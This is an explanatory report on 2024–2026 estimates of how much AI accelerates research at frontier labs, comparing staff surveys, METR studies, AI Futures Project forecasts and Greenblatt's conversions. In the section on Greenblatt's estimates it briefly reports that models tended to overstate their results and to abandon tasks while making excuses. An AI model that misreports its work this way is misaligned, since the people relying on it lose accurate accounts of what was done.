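# Published estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research at frontier labs, 2024 to 2026

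## What is being estimated

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and, increasingly, suggest what to try next. Since 2024, forecasters, evaluators and the companies themselves have published estimates of how much this speeds up AI research, ranging from about 1.1 times to 12 times. People care about the number mainly because better models could speed up the research that produces even better models, creating a feedback loop. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for automated research that doubles the pace of AI progress.

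Two estimates from spring 2026 may differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated about 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, as without any AI. Within weeks, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that AI progress overall was 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The staff were judging their own output on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, while Greenblatt was judging how fast AI as a whole improves, which depends on more than staff output.

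### How a lab makes progress

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. For example, a researcher might think of a new way to filter the training text and decide to try it before the other ideas on the list. Researchers then write the filter and the code to test it, train a few small models with and without it, watch for crashes, and work out whether the difference is real. If the gain holds up in larger models, the filter goes into the main training run, the long and very expensive computation that produces the model people use.

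All of this uses labour and compute. Labour is the time of researchers and engineers. Compute, meaning computing power, goes to both experiments and the main training runs, and help with coding does not give a lab more chips for either.

Progress also needs a unit, usually effective compute. A model can be better than its predecessor because the developer spent more computation on training it, or because better algorithms and data got more out of the same computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates effective compute by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in which a newer model uses twice the compute of an older one and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance, so effective compute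 has grown fourfold. METR defines this growth more strictly as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them.

The ordinary speed of software progress, which AI is supposed to be raising, is itself very uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is an efficiency gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

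### From a faster task to faster progress

Most published figures refer to one of five quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Task time saving | How much less human time one given task takes with AI than without it |
| Coding uplift | The factor by which AI speeds up the coding part of a researcher's or engineer's work |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which people would have to work faster, at everything, to gain as much as AI gives them |
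| Software speedup | How many times faster algorithms and training methods improve than they would with no AI help |
| Overall speedup | How many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would with no AI help, counting growth in training compute as well as software |

Each is normally smaller than the one above it. For example, a researcher might work 40 hours a week and spend 20 of them coding. (Half is a common guess. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, chose it as roughly the median of what people found reasonable.) She spends the other 20 hours reading, in meetings, deciding what to test and interpreting results. An AI agent cuts the time she spends on plotting scripts and routine data handling from 10 hours to 1, a task time saving of 10 times. The rest of her coding is fiddly work in a large shared codebase, where the agent helps little and the time falls only from 10 hours to 9.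 Her total coding time therefore falls from 20 hours to 10, a coding uplift of 2.

The speedup people notice on their own tasks is also the easiest to measure. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from a coding agent that seven of its technical staff used in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and METR divided that by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on what the staff gained. People use the agent where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out work that it would speed up less. The transcripts also include work that nobody would have done by hand. One staff member reviewed eight finished pieces of code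 and judged that 3.5 of them, with about 47% of the estimated hours, would not have existed without AI.

The researcher's other 20 hours of work have not changed, so a week's work that took 40 hours now takes 30. Her researcher uplift, measured over the whole job, is 40 divided by 30, or about 1.33. Even if an agent cut her coding time to zero, the other 20 hours would remain, so her uplift could not exceed 2 while her mix of work stayed the same.

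That last condition matters more than it seems to. METR illustrates the step with someone who now spends four hours a day coding with an agent, at a fourfold saving, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, so 20 hours of work now fits into eight, a speedup of 2.5 times. If the equal split instead describes the day before AI, coding falls from four hours to one, the day's work takes five hours instead of eight, and the speedup is 1.6 times. The results differ because in the first case the person writes far more code than before, and 2.5 is right only if the additional code is worth as much as the original code per hour it would have taken without AI.

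Researcher uplift is the hardest of the five to picture. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which calls it "serial labor acceleration", defines it by imagining that a company can either keep its AI tools or lose them and have everyone work faster by some factor at everything, including meetings. The uplift is the factor at which the company would have no preference. Ajeya Cotra of METR compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher living in a time-warp bubble and experiencing ten days for each day outside. This is worth much more than ten times the staff, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much useful work done in an hour as one person. So a company that reports "the equivalent of" so many additional employees is claiming a smaller uplift than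 the number may suggest.

If everyone at the lab gets the same 1.33-fold gain, their experiments still have to run on the chips the lab already had, so ideas come faster but wait longer to be tested. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, roughly half of a small gain in labour carries over to software progress, which becomes about 1.15 times as fast as it would have been. The actual fraction is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

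The last factor is training compute, which grows as fast as the company can buy chips. Suppose that in a year without AI help, better software would multiply effective compute by 9 and bigger training runs would multiply it by 3. Together they would multiply it by 27, which is three triplings, two of them from software. If AI makes software progress 1.15 times as fast, software supplies 2.3 triplings in a year while training compute still supplies one. The total is 3.3 triplings instead of 3, an overall speedup of 1.1. AI progress at the lab is then about 10% faster, even though the researcher's scripts take a tenth of the time.

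The order of the five could change. If AI became better at choosing experiments than at writing code, researcher uplift would overtake coding uplift. For now, most people, including the companies, expect the speedup to shrink at each step. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling headcount or hourly productivity.

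Different definitions explain only part of the gap between 4 and 1.2. If the staff's 4 were a true researcher uplift, Redwood Research's conversion would put the overall speedup at about 1.75. Either the staff were estimating something closer to the time saved on tasks, or at least one side was wrong about how much the models help.

### Two baselines

All five quantities compare the present with a counterfactual in which the same company, in the same month, has no AI help. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, and people define it differently. Anthropic's staff compared their output with what they could do without access to any AI models. Redwood Research also allows a version in which people keep the AI of 2020, which would have been of little use to them.

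Other estimates use the pace ratio, which is the present rate of improvement on a capability index divided by the rate in an earlier period, whatever the cause. The index is usually the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. A single benchmark hardly distinguishes between models that all score near zero, as early models do, or near 100%, as later ones do. To address this, Epoch AI uses results from models tested on several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones.

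Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The record in early November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Because the units are arbitrary, a rise of 10 points a year means nothing by itself, but if the best score rises 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, the pace of progress on the index has doubled and the pace ratio is 2. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, that also covers its unreleased models. Both versions share the faults of benchmarks, especially that developers can tune their models to do well on them.

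A pace ratio of 2 does not show that AI doubled the pace, because a lab may also have hired more people, built better tools or bought more chips. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not basing its safety threshold on the lab's total pace alone. New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gives two other possible explanations for the jump in Anthropic's score in 2026. The company had been lagging on the index and may have caught up, or it may have put an unusually large amount of compute into one round of training, which it could not keep doing.

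The ratio can also understate AI's contribution. As Cotra stresses, efficiency gains get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be contributing a good deal while the index climbs at its old rate. This weakens Anthropic's inference that if the index shows no acceleration, AI-driven acceleration is probably absent too.

Estimates also depend on which earlier period is used for comparison. METR's 2025 forecasting study defined a threefold acceleration as any two years before 2029 with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's later assessment of Anthropic used March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period. Researchers already had chatbots then, and coding agents for part of that time, so the baseline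 includes some AI help. A ratio against those months therefore does not measure the speedup over having no AI, even if AI caused all of the change.

### Who makes the estimates, and from what

Surveys draw on people who use AI tools all day, including models that outsiders have never seen. But each respondent has to imagine how a project would have gone without AI, and may be thinking of the tasks where it helped most. A randomised trial avoids this guesswork by randomly assigning some tasks to be done with AI and others without. METR ran one with software developers in 2025 and has since found such trials more expensive to run, because participants now lose so much by working without AI.

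Outside forecasters such as Greenblatt rely mainly on judgement, combining public models, company statements and their own experience with the tools into a best guess. This lets them account for things that aren't in any dataset, but it also makes their estimates hard to check. Greenblatt states most of the estimates in *My picture of the present in AI* without arguing for them.

A third group builds economic models consisting of a few equations. Kwa starts from one published number, the growth in the amount of code each Anthropic contributor merges, adds assumptions about how much coding matters to research, and derives a researcher uplift. Readers can see every step and change the assumptions, which some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute.

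Internal data would settle more than any of these, but hardly anyone outside the companies has it. Chan and colleagues want labs to track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, and where the compute goes. The closest example of such access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw training metrics, compute figures and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, so readers can see only part of the basis for METR's conclusions.

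## The AI Futures Project's estimates, from AI 2027 onward

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year, so many readers expect its estimates of the present speedup to be higher than they are. The group's forecasts start from these estimates because the more AI already speeds up research, the sooner it can do the research alone.

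### The survey and the scenario

The AI Futures Project's first figures came from a survey conducted between November 2024 and March 2025. The group asked a handful of researchers with frontier-lab experience by what factor AI assistance was multiplying productivity on algorithmic progress. The question covered the whole company rather than the respondent's own work, so the answers are estimates of software speedup. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, summarized four answers from late 2024 as about 1.1 to 1.2. He later gave the full list as 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The lowest answer came from someone who had already left frontier research, and Lifland disagreed with the researcher who said 2.

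He thought the answers were probably too high generally. He suspected that people who fill in a form without discussing it with anyone deduct too little for the time experiments spend waiting for chips. At least two respondents' other answers suggested that they did not distinguish labour from progress at all. With so few answers, two such mistakes could easily move the median.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) used lower numbers for the starting point. It follows a fictional leading company called OpenBrain, and a panel on the scenario's website tracks the company's "AI R&D progress multiplier". The panel showed 1.05 for December 2024, 1.13 for April 2025, 1.21 for August and 1.30 for December. In the chapter on early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants, a multiplier of 1.5.

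Lifland described the panel's values as rough best guesses, which the group probably made mostly separately and then checked against the survey. No formula connects the survey's 1.2 with the panel's 1.05. One reader objected that cutting a 20% speedup to 5% after the fact might hide a real signal. The reader thought the true figure in spring 2025 was nearer 2, partly because engineers were reporting large gains and METR's time horizon had started to grow faster. (The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time.) Lifland attributed the faster growth mainly to reasoning models. But he agreed that a repeat of the survey would probably give a median of about 1.33, well above the panel's 1.13 for that month. He expected people outside the frontier labs to report even larger speedups, because their work depends less on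 compute and more often starts from an empty codebase.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the scenario's technical supplement, defines the multiplier exactly by comparing two versions of the leading AI project, one that uses AI to improve its algorithms and one that is not allowed to. Neither may scale up its compute much. If the second needs N weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one week, the multiplier, or software speedup, is N.

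The "without AI" baselines still include older AI systems. The supplement excludes only systems from after 2024, the website panel excludes those from after 2023, and the survey originally excluded those from after 2022. Lifland conceded that this was confusing. Each baseline makes the multiplier slightly lower than a comparison with no AI at all would, though the differences are probably small because the early systems helped so little.

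The supplement also estimates the effect of AI that is extremely good at coding and nothing else. It defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and that the company could run as 30 agents per researcher on 5% of its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would speed up coding about 100 times, but they put the multiplier at only 5. In the typical month they describe, each team does one small training run a week and spends the days between debugging with even smaller runs. Instant code would shorten the debugging, but the team would still have to wait for the training run, discuss the result and choose what to try next. They put the multiplier at 25 only once AI also matches the best human researchers at interpreting results and choosing experiments.

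### The December 2025 model

AI 2027's panel projected a multiplier of 1.3 by December 2025, but at that point the AI Futures Project thought the actual multiplier was lower. That month it replaced its old forecasting models with a new one, which estimated the current software speedup at about 1.1 using Lifland's median parameters.

The old supplement assigned the speedup at each milestone by judgement. The new model calculates it from coding labour. It divides coding into many tasks, each of which can be automated once models reach a certain level of effective compute. It then combines human and AI labour across the tasks so that extra labour on one barely makes up for a shortage on another. An agent that writes unlimited plotting scripts therefore adds less to the total than its output would suggest.

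The group's median estimate was that having AI was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers, along with the staff to coordinate them. The group calls this "parallel" uplift, and it is easy to mistake for a speedup. Its website gave the figure as 1.6 instead of 1.8 for a while because nobody had updated the text after a late change. More engineers do not speed up a project in proportion, so the model takes the square root of 1.8, which gives a coding uplift of about 1.34. By the same rule, four times as many engineers finish the coding twice as fast. The model then reduces 1.34 to about 1.1, because the work also depends on experiment compute and people still choose most of the experiments.

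The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. In the closest comparison, which uses Lifland's median parameters, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years come from the newer model's lower estimate of how much AI contributes to research before it can do all of the coding.

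There were two reasons for this. First, the old model ignored diminishing returns. It assumed, without its makers noticing, that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would also permanently grow twice as fast. In practice, faster researchers reach the harder problems sooner, so part of the gain disappears. Second, the new model assumes a much smaller speedup midway between the present and the superhuman coder. The old model assumed that when AI had covered half the distance in effective compute (counted in factors of ten), it had also covered half the distance in speedup (on a logarithmic scale), which would be about 2.3 if the speedup started at 1.1 and ended at 5. A bug in the old code caused about half of this second difference, and an optimistic choice of curve caused the rest.

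Another year came from counting experiment compute as an input to software progress, since the old timelines model had counted only labour. This year arguably belongs with the two already described, because the change also reduces the benefit of faster researchers. The remaining two years came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and from changes to other parameters.

Kokotajlo was unhappy with the new model's basis. It estimated the date of full coding automation by extrapolating METR's time horizon, and nobody knew what time horizon would be long enough. He wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if someone had run a good study of it every six months for the past few years. Early in 2026 a member of the group still doubted that uplift could narrow the forecast much, because there was so little evidence about its current level or how it was growing.

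The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), had little to do with the speedup. It forecasts the Automated Coder, a milestone somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The main reasons were faster growth in time horizons and, for Kokotajlo, how impressive he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The group also raised its estimate of present coding uplift, but only because time had passed since the previous estimate.

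### Kokotajlo's estimate of 2

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred basis for forecasting the Automated Coder. The regular studies Kokotajlo had wanted still did not exist, so he based his median estimate of 2 on the available evidence.

Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, the bottom of a range of 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's work with software developers. METR itself considers the range too low because developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part. The high-end figure is 4, the geometric mean from a spring 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. Kokotajlo also had a private estimate of 1.7 from Ryan Greenblatt. It covers all research labour, so Kokotajlo presumes Greenblatt's figure for coding alone would be higher.

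The coding uplift might have to be a good deal higher. If a researcher spends half her week coding and gets no help from AI with the rest, her coding would have to go nearly 6 times as fast for her whole job to go 1.7 times as fast. With a coding uplift of 2, coding would have to fill more than four fifths of her week. So if both numbers are right, AI must already be helping a lot with work other than coding. It seems more likely that Kokotajlo reached his 2 by compromising between conflicting sources and giving real weight to METR's low figures, so it shouldn't count as further evidence alongside the estimates it draws on.

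A coding uplift of 2 is also compatible with a software speedup of only 1.1 or 1.2. The researcher whose agent writes her plotting scripts has this uplift, and if everyone at her lab gained as much, software progress would be about 1.15 times as fast.

Lifland and a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, set their own values for the same parameters. Lifland thinks uplift has been growing more slowly than the Anthropic surveys suggest. He chose his uplift numbers after looking at the simplified model's results, which the group disclosed as an exception because its members otherwise tried not to see results first. Models already slow people down when the models' judgement is poor or when someone has to check whether they did what they were asked. Halstead worries that if these faults improve more slowly than technical skill, they could become the main limit, which would slow growth in uplift.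 Partly for such reasons, Halstead lowered the full model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### Extrapolating the uplift

The simplest version of the August forecast has three parameters: the present coding uplift, the time it takes for uplift minus 1 to double, and the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help at all, so what doubles is the gain from AI. With a present uplift *u*, a doubling time *d* and a target *U*, the wait is

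*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a coding uplift of 2, a 5-month doubling time for the gain (uplift minus 1) and a target uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Coding uplift would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty. Counting from August 2026, it would reach 20 in May 2028.

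The group's full model has a median target of 32 instead of 20, but using 32 would add less than four months to the forecast. Kokotajlo thinks 32 is a bit too high because the model does not account for companies using AI on tasks it does less efficiently than people. The target's small effect is a large part of why the group prefers uplift to time horizons. In a single update that spring, Kokotajlo had lowered his median for the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

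The present uplift matters much more, as the same formula shows for the low and high figures he considered.

| Present coding uplift | Doublings needed to reach 20 | Wait if the gain doubles every 5 months | Wait if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 8.9 | 44 months | 31 months |
| 2, his median | 4.2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4, the Anthropic staff survey | 2.7 | 13 months | 9 months |

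The doubling time is the weakest of the three parameters. It comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain above 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings at roughly two months each. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-run capability trend, so the group replaced its release date with the later date on which the trend would have produced a model that good. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both think the growth is slower.

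He accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that a bias distorts the doubling time much only if it grows over time. That is true if people exaggerate the gain by the same proportion in every survey. But these two surveys also differed in who answered and how Anthropic summarised the answers. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean from a different group. The first gain is also so small that a modest error in it changes the doubling time a lot. If those heavy users had said 1.5 instead of 1.25, the first gain would be twice as large, so there would be one fewer doubling between the surveys, and the corrected doubling time would be nearly 5 months instead of 3.5.

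One reader questioned whether the extrapolation makes sense, arguing that multiplying the output of zero programmers still gives zero, so a company could have an uplift of 50 and still be unable to lay anyone off. The group replied that AI is taking over coding work gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. That seems reasonable as long as the remaining human work keeps shrinking. If AI remains unable to do some small part of the job, such as deciding what the software should do, uplift could pass 20 while the engineers are still needed.

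In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, so the gain doubles faster as full automation approaches. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the version based on uplift gives a median of autumn 2027, some months before the simple formula's date, and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. The group also ran the model with time horizons and with the leading AI company's revenue in place of uplift, and the three dates were close. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became somewhat more confident. But the same few people guessed the parameters for all three versions, and the group admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

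The August update also stopped treating the present rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, because the group now thinks AI's contribution is too big to ignore. Keeping the old assumption would have made the forecast too fast. The model would have underestimated how much growth in effective compute had contributed to recent gains in capability, and so would have overestimated the gains from future growth.

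If coding uplift has followed Kokotajlo's trend since August, his August estimate of 2 would have risen to about 2.7 by early December 2026. Models may have improved faster than the group projected, however. In August it put the frontier at 161 on the ECI, rising by 15 points a year, and November's record of 174 was about nine points above that path. Uplift depends on capability in the group's model, so a jump of this size would put current uplift above 2.7.

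### How the scenario has held up

For each quantity that the scenario predicted, such as benchmark scores or company revenue, the group also estimates how fast actual progress has been relative to the prediction. Early in 2026, overall progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which quantities it counts and how it averages them. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

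The speedup has lagged well behind most of the other quantities, partly because the group revised its estimate of the starting point. After the scenario was published, METR released a 2025 trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI, and the group decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Measured from the scenario's original 1.13, a software speedup of 1.1 at the end of the year would count as no progress, even if the real figure had been rising all year. The group has said that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. The grade also compares one estimate with another, since nobody has directly measured the speedup at a leading lab, whereas benchmark scores and revenue are observable.

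In August the group also began to estimate the speedup from public models separately from the speedup inside the companies. It had previously used one number for both, although the scenario has two. Company staff often get new models before the public does. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so an estimate based on public models would have missed any speedup from it during those weeks.

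## Ryan Greenblatt's case for a small speedup

Ryan Greenblatt published his estimates in *My picture of the present in AI* at the start of April 2026. He knew then that Anthropic had a new model called Mythos, but he had not seen its results. He guessed that AI was making research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year, but he put the overall speedup at only 1.15 to 1.2. Several other forecasters have since relied on his numbers.

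Greenblatt's definition of engineering includes writing code, deciding which features to build, working out how to structure the software, and meeting other engineers about it. The 1.6 is therefore broader than a coding uplift but narrower than a researcher uplift, which would include the rest of research. He attributed the rise since January to better models and tools, more staff using them, and people learning how to work with AI, partly by taking on projects where it helps more. He offered all of this as his best guess, and warned that some claims in the post were highly speculative and some would certainly be wrong.

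### From a tenfold time saving to 1.2

Greenblatt accepts that AI saves people a lot of time on particular tasks, and he estimates that it speeds up many engineering and research tasks by 3 to 10 times. He thinks an engineer asked how much longer her current work would take without AI might correctly answer anywhere from 3 to 20 times.

He considers this the wrong question, because AI has changed what people work on. They do more of the low-value tasks that AI makes quick, and they take on tasks they used to lack the skills for. Suppose a researcher has an agent build an interactive page for browsing her results. Building it by hand would have taken her two days, but without AI she would have made do with a table, so the page is worth much less to her than two days of work. Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 is instead the increase in working speed that would be worth as much to a lab as the AI.

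He also lowers his estimate because AI-written code is generally sloppier and less reliable, and often nobody fully understands how it works or what it assumes. Some kinds of error have become rarer, though, because testing takes less effort with AI. Labs can also tolerate a lot of sloppiness in their experiments, which are mostly small projects that people and models can still understand fairly well.

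Greenblatt thought that when success is easy to check, models given a lot of computing power and a custom set-up could often finish tasks that would take the best human experts months. But he guessed that on engineering tasks picked at random at Anthropic, weighted by their value, the best internal model matched the company's engineers only up to tasks of about five hours. At that length, about half the time, the model would do better than a randomly chosen engineer who knew that part of the code. He blamed part of the shortfall on bad habits that models had at the time and that were hard to correct with prompting, such as overstating their results or giving up on a task and making excuses.

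Greenblatt lowers 1.6 to 1.15 or 1.2 to account for research labour other than engineering, for experiment compute, and for the 20 to 40% of AI progress that he credits to larger training runs and more spending on data. He did not say in this post how much of the reduction was due to engineering's share of labour or to compute, but within two weeks he published a conversion that supplies most of the missing detail.

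Greenblatt thought AI was speeding up Anthropic the most, then OpenAI, with Google DeepMind well behind. He thought Anthropic had the best internal models for engineering and had adapted its working habits better, while Google DeepMind's models were much worse at coding and at acting as agents. But he could imagine that Anthropic's public models were better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones, in which case some outside customers would be gaining more than OpenAI. He could also imagine that most of Google DeepMind's staff were using Anthropic's models under a deal over computing power, which would make their speedup much larger than he had guessed.

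One reader disputed the order of Greenblatt's top two, having found OpenAI's models smarter at difficult engineering and mathematics, while Claude ran for longer without stopping, which suits routine work. A frontier lab might well get more from the smarter model. Greenblatt's ranking depends on his impressions of the models and on guesses about how each company uses them, so it deserves less confidence than his speedup figures, which are also fairly uncertain.

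### The revision after Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a reader asked Greenblatt how the news changed his estimates. He replied at first that he had priced it in, because the model was about as good as he had expected. He later decided that he had been "a bit dumb". Before the announcement, he recalled, he would have expected Mythos to be worth six or seven months of progress beyond Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's published results suggested about eight. So his expectation had been reasonable, but he had not carried that much progress through to his other numbers. (He told readers to discount the recollection, since he had never written the forecast down.)

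He therefore raised his estimate of the engineering speedup at Anthropic from 1.6 to 1.75, and his estimate of the task length at which the model matched Anthropic's engineers from 5 hours to 6.5. His estimate of the overall speedup became about 1.2, but he wrote under *My picture of the present in AI* that he was "even less confident" in that number.

That month he also gave his first figure for research labour as a whole, a researcher uplift of about 1.55 with Mythos Preview. He called this a low-confidence, imprecise guess. He estimated an uplift of about 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best public model at the start of the year. By August he had privately given the AI Futures Project a figure of 1.7.

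| | Research engineering | Researcher uplift | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 1.4 | 1.3 | not given |
| Early April, before the Mythos Preview results | 1.6 | not given | 1.15 to 1.2 |
| April, with Mythos Preview | 1.75 | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| By August | not given | 1.7 | not given |

The two figures for Mythos Preview, 1.75 and 1.55, are surprisingly close. If AI helped only with engineering, engineering would have to take up more than four fifths of a researcher's time for both figures to be right. That could be true, because Greenblatt defines engineering broadly, but he probably also thinks AI helps somewhat with the rest.

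His conversion turns a researcher uplift of 1.55 into a software speedup of about 1.27 and an overall speedup of about 1.18, in line with the 1.2 he gave. It would turn January's uplift of 1.3 into an overall speedup of 1.10, and August's 1.7 into 1.23. The gain in labour more than doubled between those months, while the overall pace rose by little more than a tenth. An outsider watching benchmark scores could easily miss a change of that size.

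Kwa used the conversion but disagreed with the numbers Greenblatt put into it. In July, Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output that researcher uplift there was around 2.5.

### What a true 4 would mean

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported its staff's figure of a fourfold gain in productivity, and said that it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience of the model. Greenblatt could not tell what Anthropic meant by productivity, or whether the company believed the figure. In a post for Redwood Research, he worked out what would follow if the figure were literally true.

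The most straightforward reading is that the figure of 4 is a researcher uplift. By Greenblatt's conversion, algorithms would then improve about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms, so AI as a whole would improve about 1.75 times as fast, not far short of the doubling in Anthropic's safety policy. He is unsure how much labour matters relative to experiment compute, and the other weights he finds somewhat plausible would give a result between about 1.3 and 2.1.

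If the speedup really were 4x, Greenblatt's forecasts would also shorten. His median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that roughly equals people at AI research as a whole would move from five years away to about 2.5. This is mainly because he would conclude that AI was already much closer to automating research than he had thought, since models that still had far to go should not be able to quadruple anyone's speed. The faster pace itself would account for very little of the change.

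One reader suspected Greenblatt of double-counting. The staff had compared Mythos Preview with having no AI at all, but any sensible forecast already assumed that Anthropic had some help from earlier models. Greenblatt replied that he had estimated 1.3 for Opus 4.5, so a jump to 4 would still have been enormous.

Greenblatt thought a true 4 very unlikely. He based this on using the model himself and talking to people at Anthropic, not on how dramatic the consequences of a 4 would be. He believed that employees who understood the question and had thought it through would answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. The staff may have been thinking of the time saved on their current tasks. His own use and private conversations are a weak basis for an outsider to reject the company's only published figure, and readers could not check those conversations. They also could not check the 4, because Anthropic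 had published almost nothing about the survey.

The 4 was harder to interpret because Anthropic also estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40. Greenblatt's conversion requires only about 5.3, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. His formula implies that an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast, although he trusts it only up to about 30. He saw two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic might be making decisions with a model of AI progress that gave much less cause for worry than any public one, in which case he wanted the company to publish it or have outsiders review it. Or the staff's answers might mostly reflect a general impression, and Anthropic might expect the pace to double only when people started answering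 40.

Greenblatt had a smaller complaint about the system card's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that if AI did help to lift Mythos Preview above the earlier trend, the help came from previous models, not the new one. He thought this was backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, the company should expect a stronger model to speed it up even more.

Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to say what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. He said the company should be open about it if it regarded the survey as low-effort, and could leave such surveys out in future if it thought they were uninformative. He also wanted precise estimates, with reasons, from the company and from senior people such as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Ideally, he wanted an outside group to interview staff and managers at all the labs in the same way. Anthropic soon published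 more about the survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt thanked it for doing so.

Greenblatt would prefer a survey of employees who understand the different definitions and are interested in forecasting to one of a representative sample. This would avoid the confusion about what people are estimating. But it would also select people who have read the same forecasts as he has, so their agreement with him would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

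Some readers thought even a clear survey would give the wrong answer. One argued that a company's speedup isn't the average of its employees' speedups. If AI makes the slowest step four times as fast, the whole process speeds up only until the next-slowest step limits it, so most employees could work four times as fast while the company sped up much less. Someone replied that this was true but probably not the main reason for the gap. Another reader expected the company to move people and money to whatever step had become the slowest. That would recover some of the gain, though perhaps not quickly enough when a new model arrives every few months.

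Another objection, from a reader of Redwood Research's blog, concerned researcher uplift itself. People who worked four times as fast without AI would still write less code than people with AI, because writing code themselves would still take more effort than having an agent write it. They would spend the extra time on other work. An uplift of 4 therefore describes how valuable AI is to the company, but a company with AI would do noticeably different research from a company of people working four times as fast.

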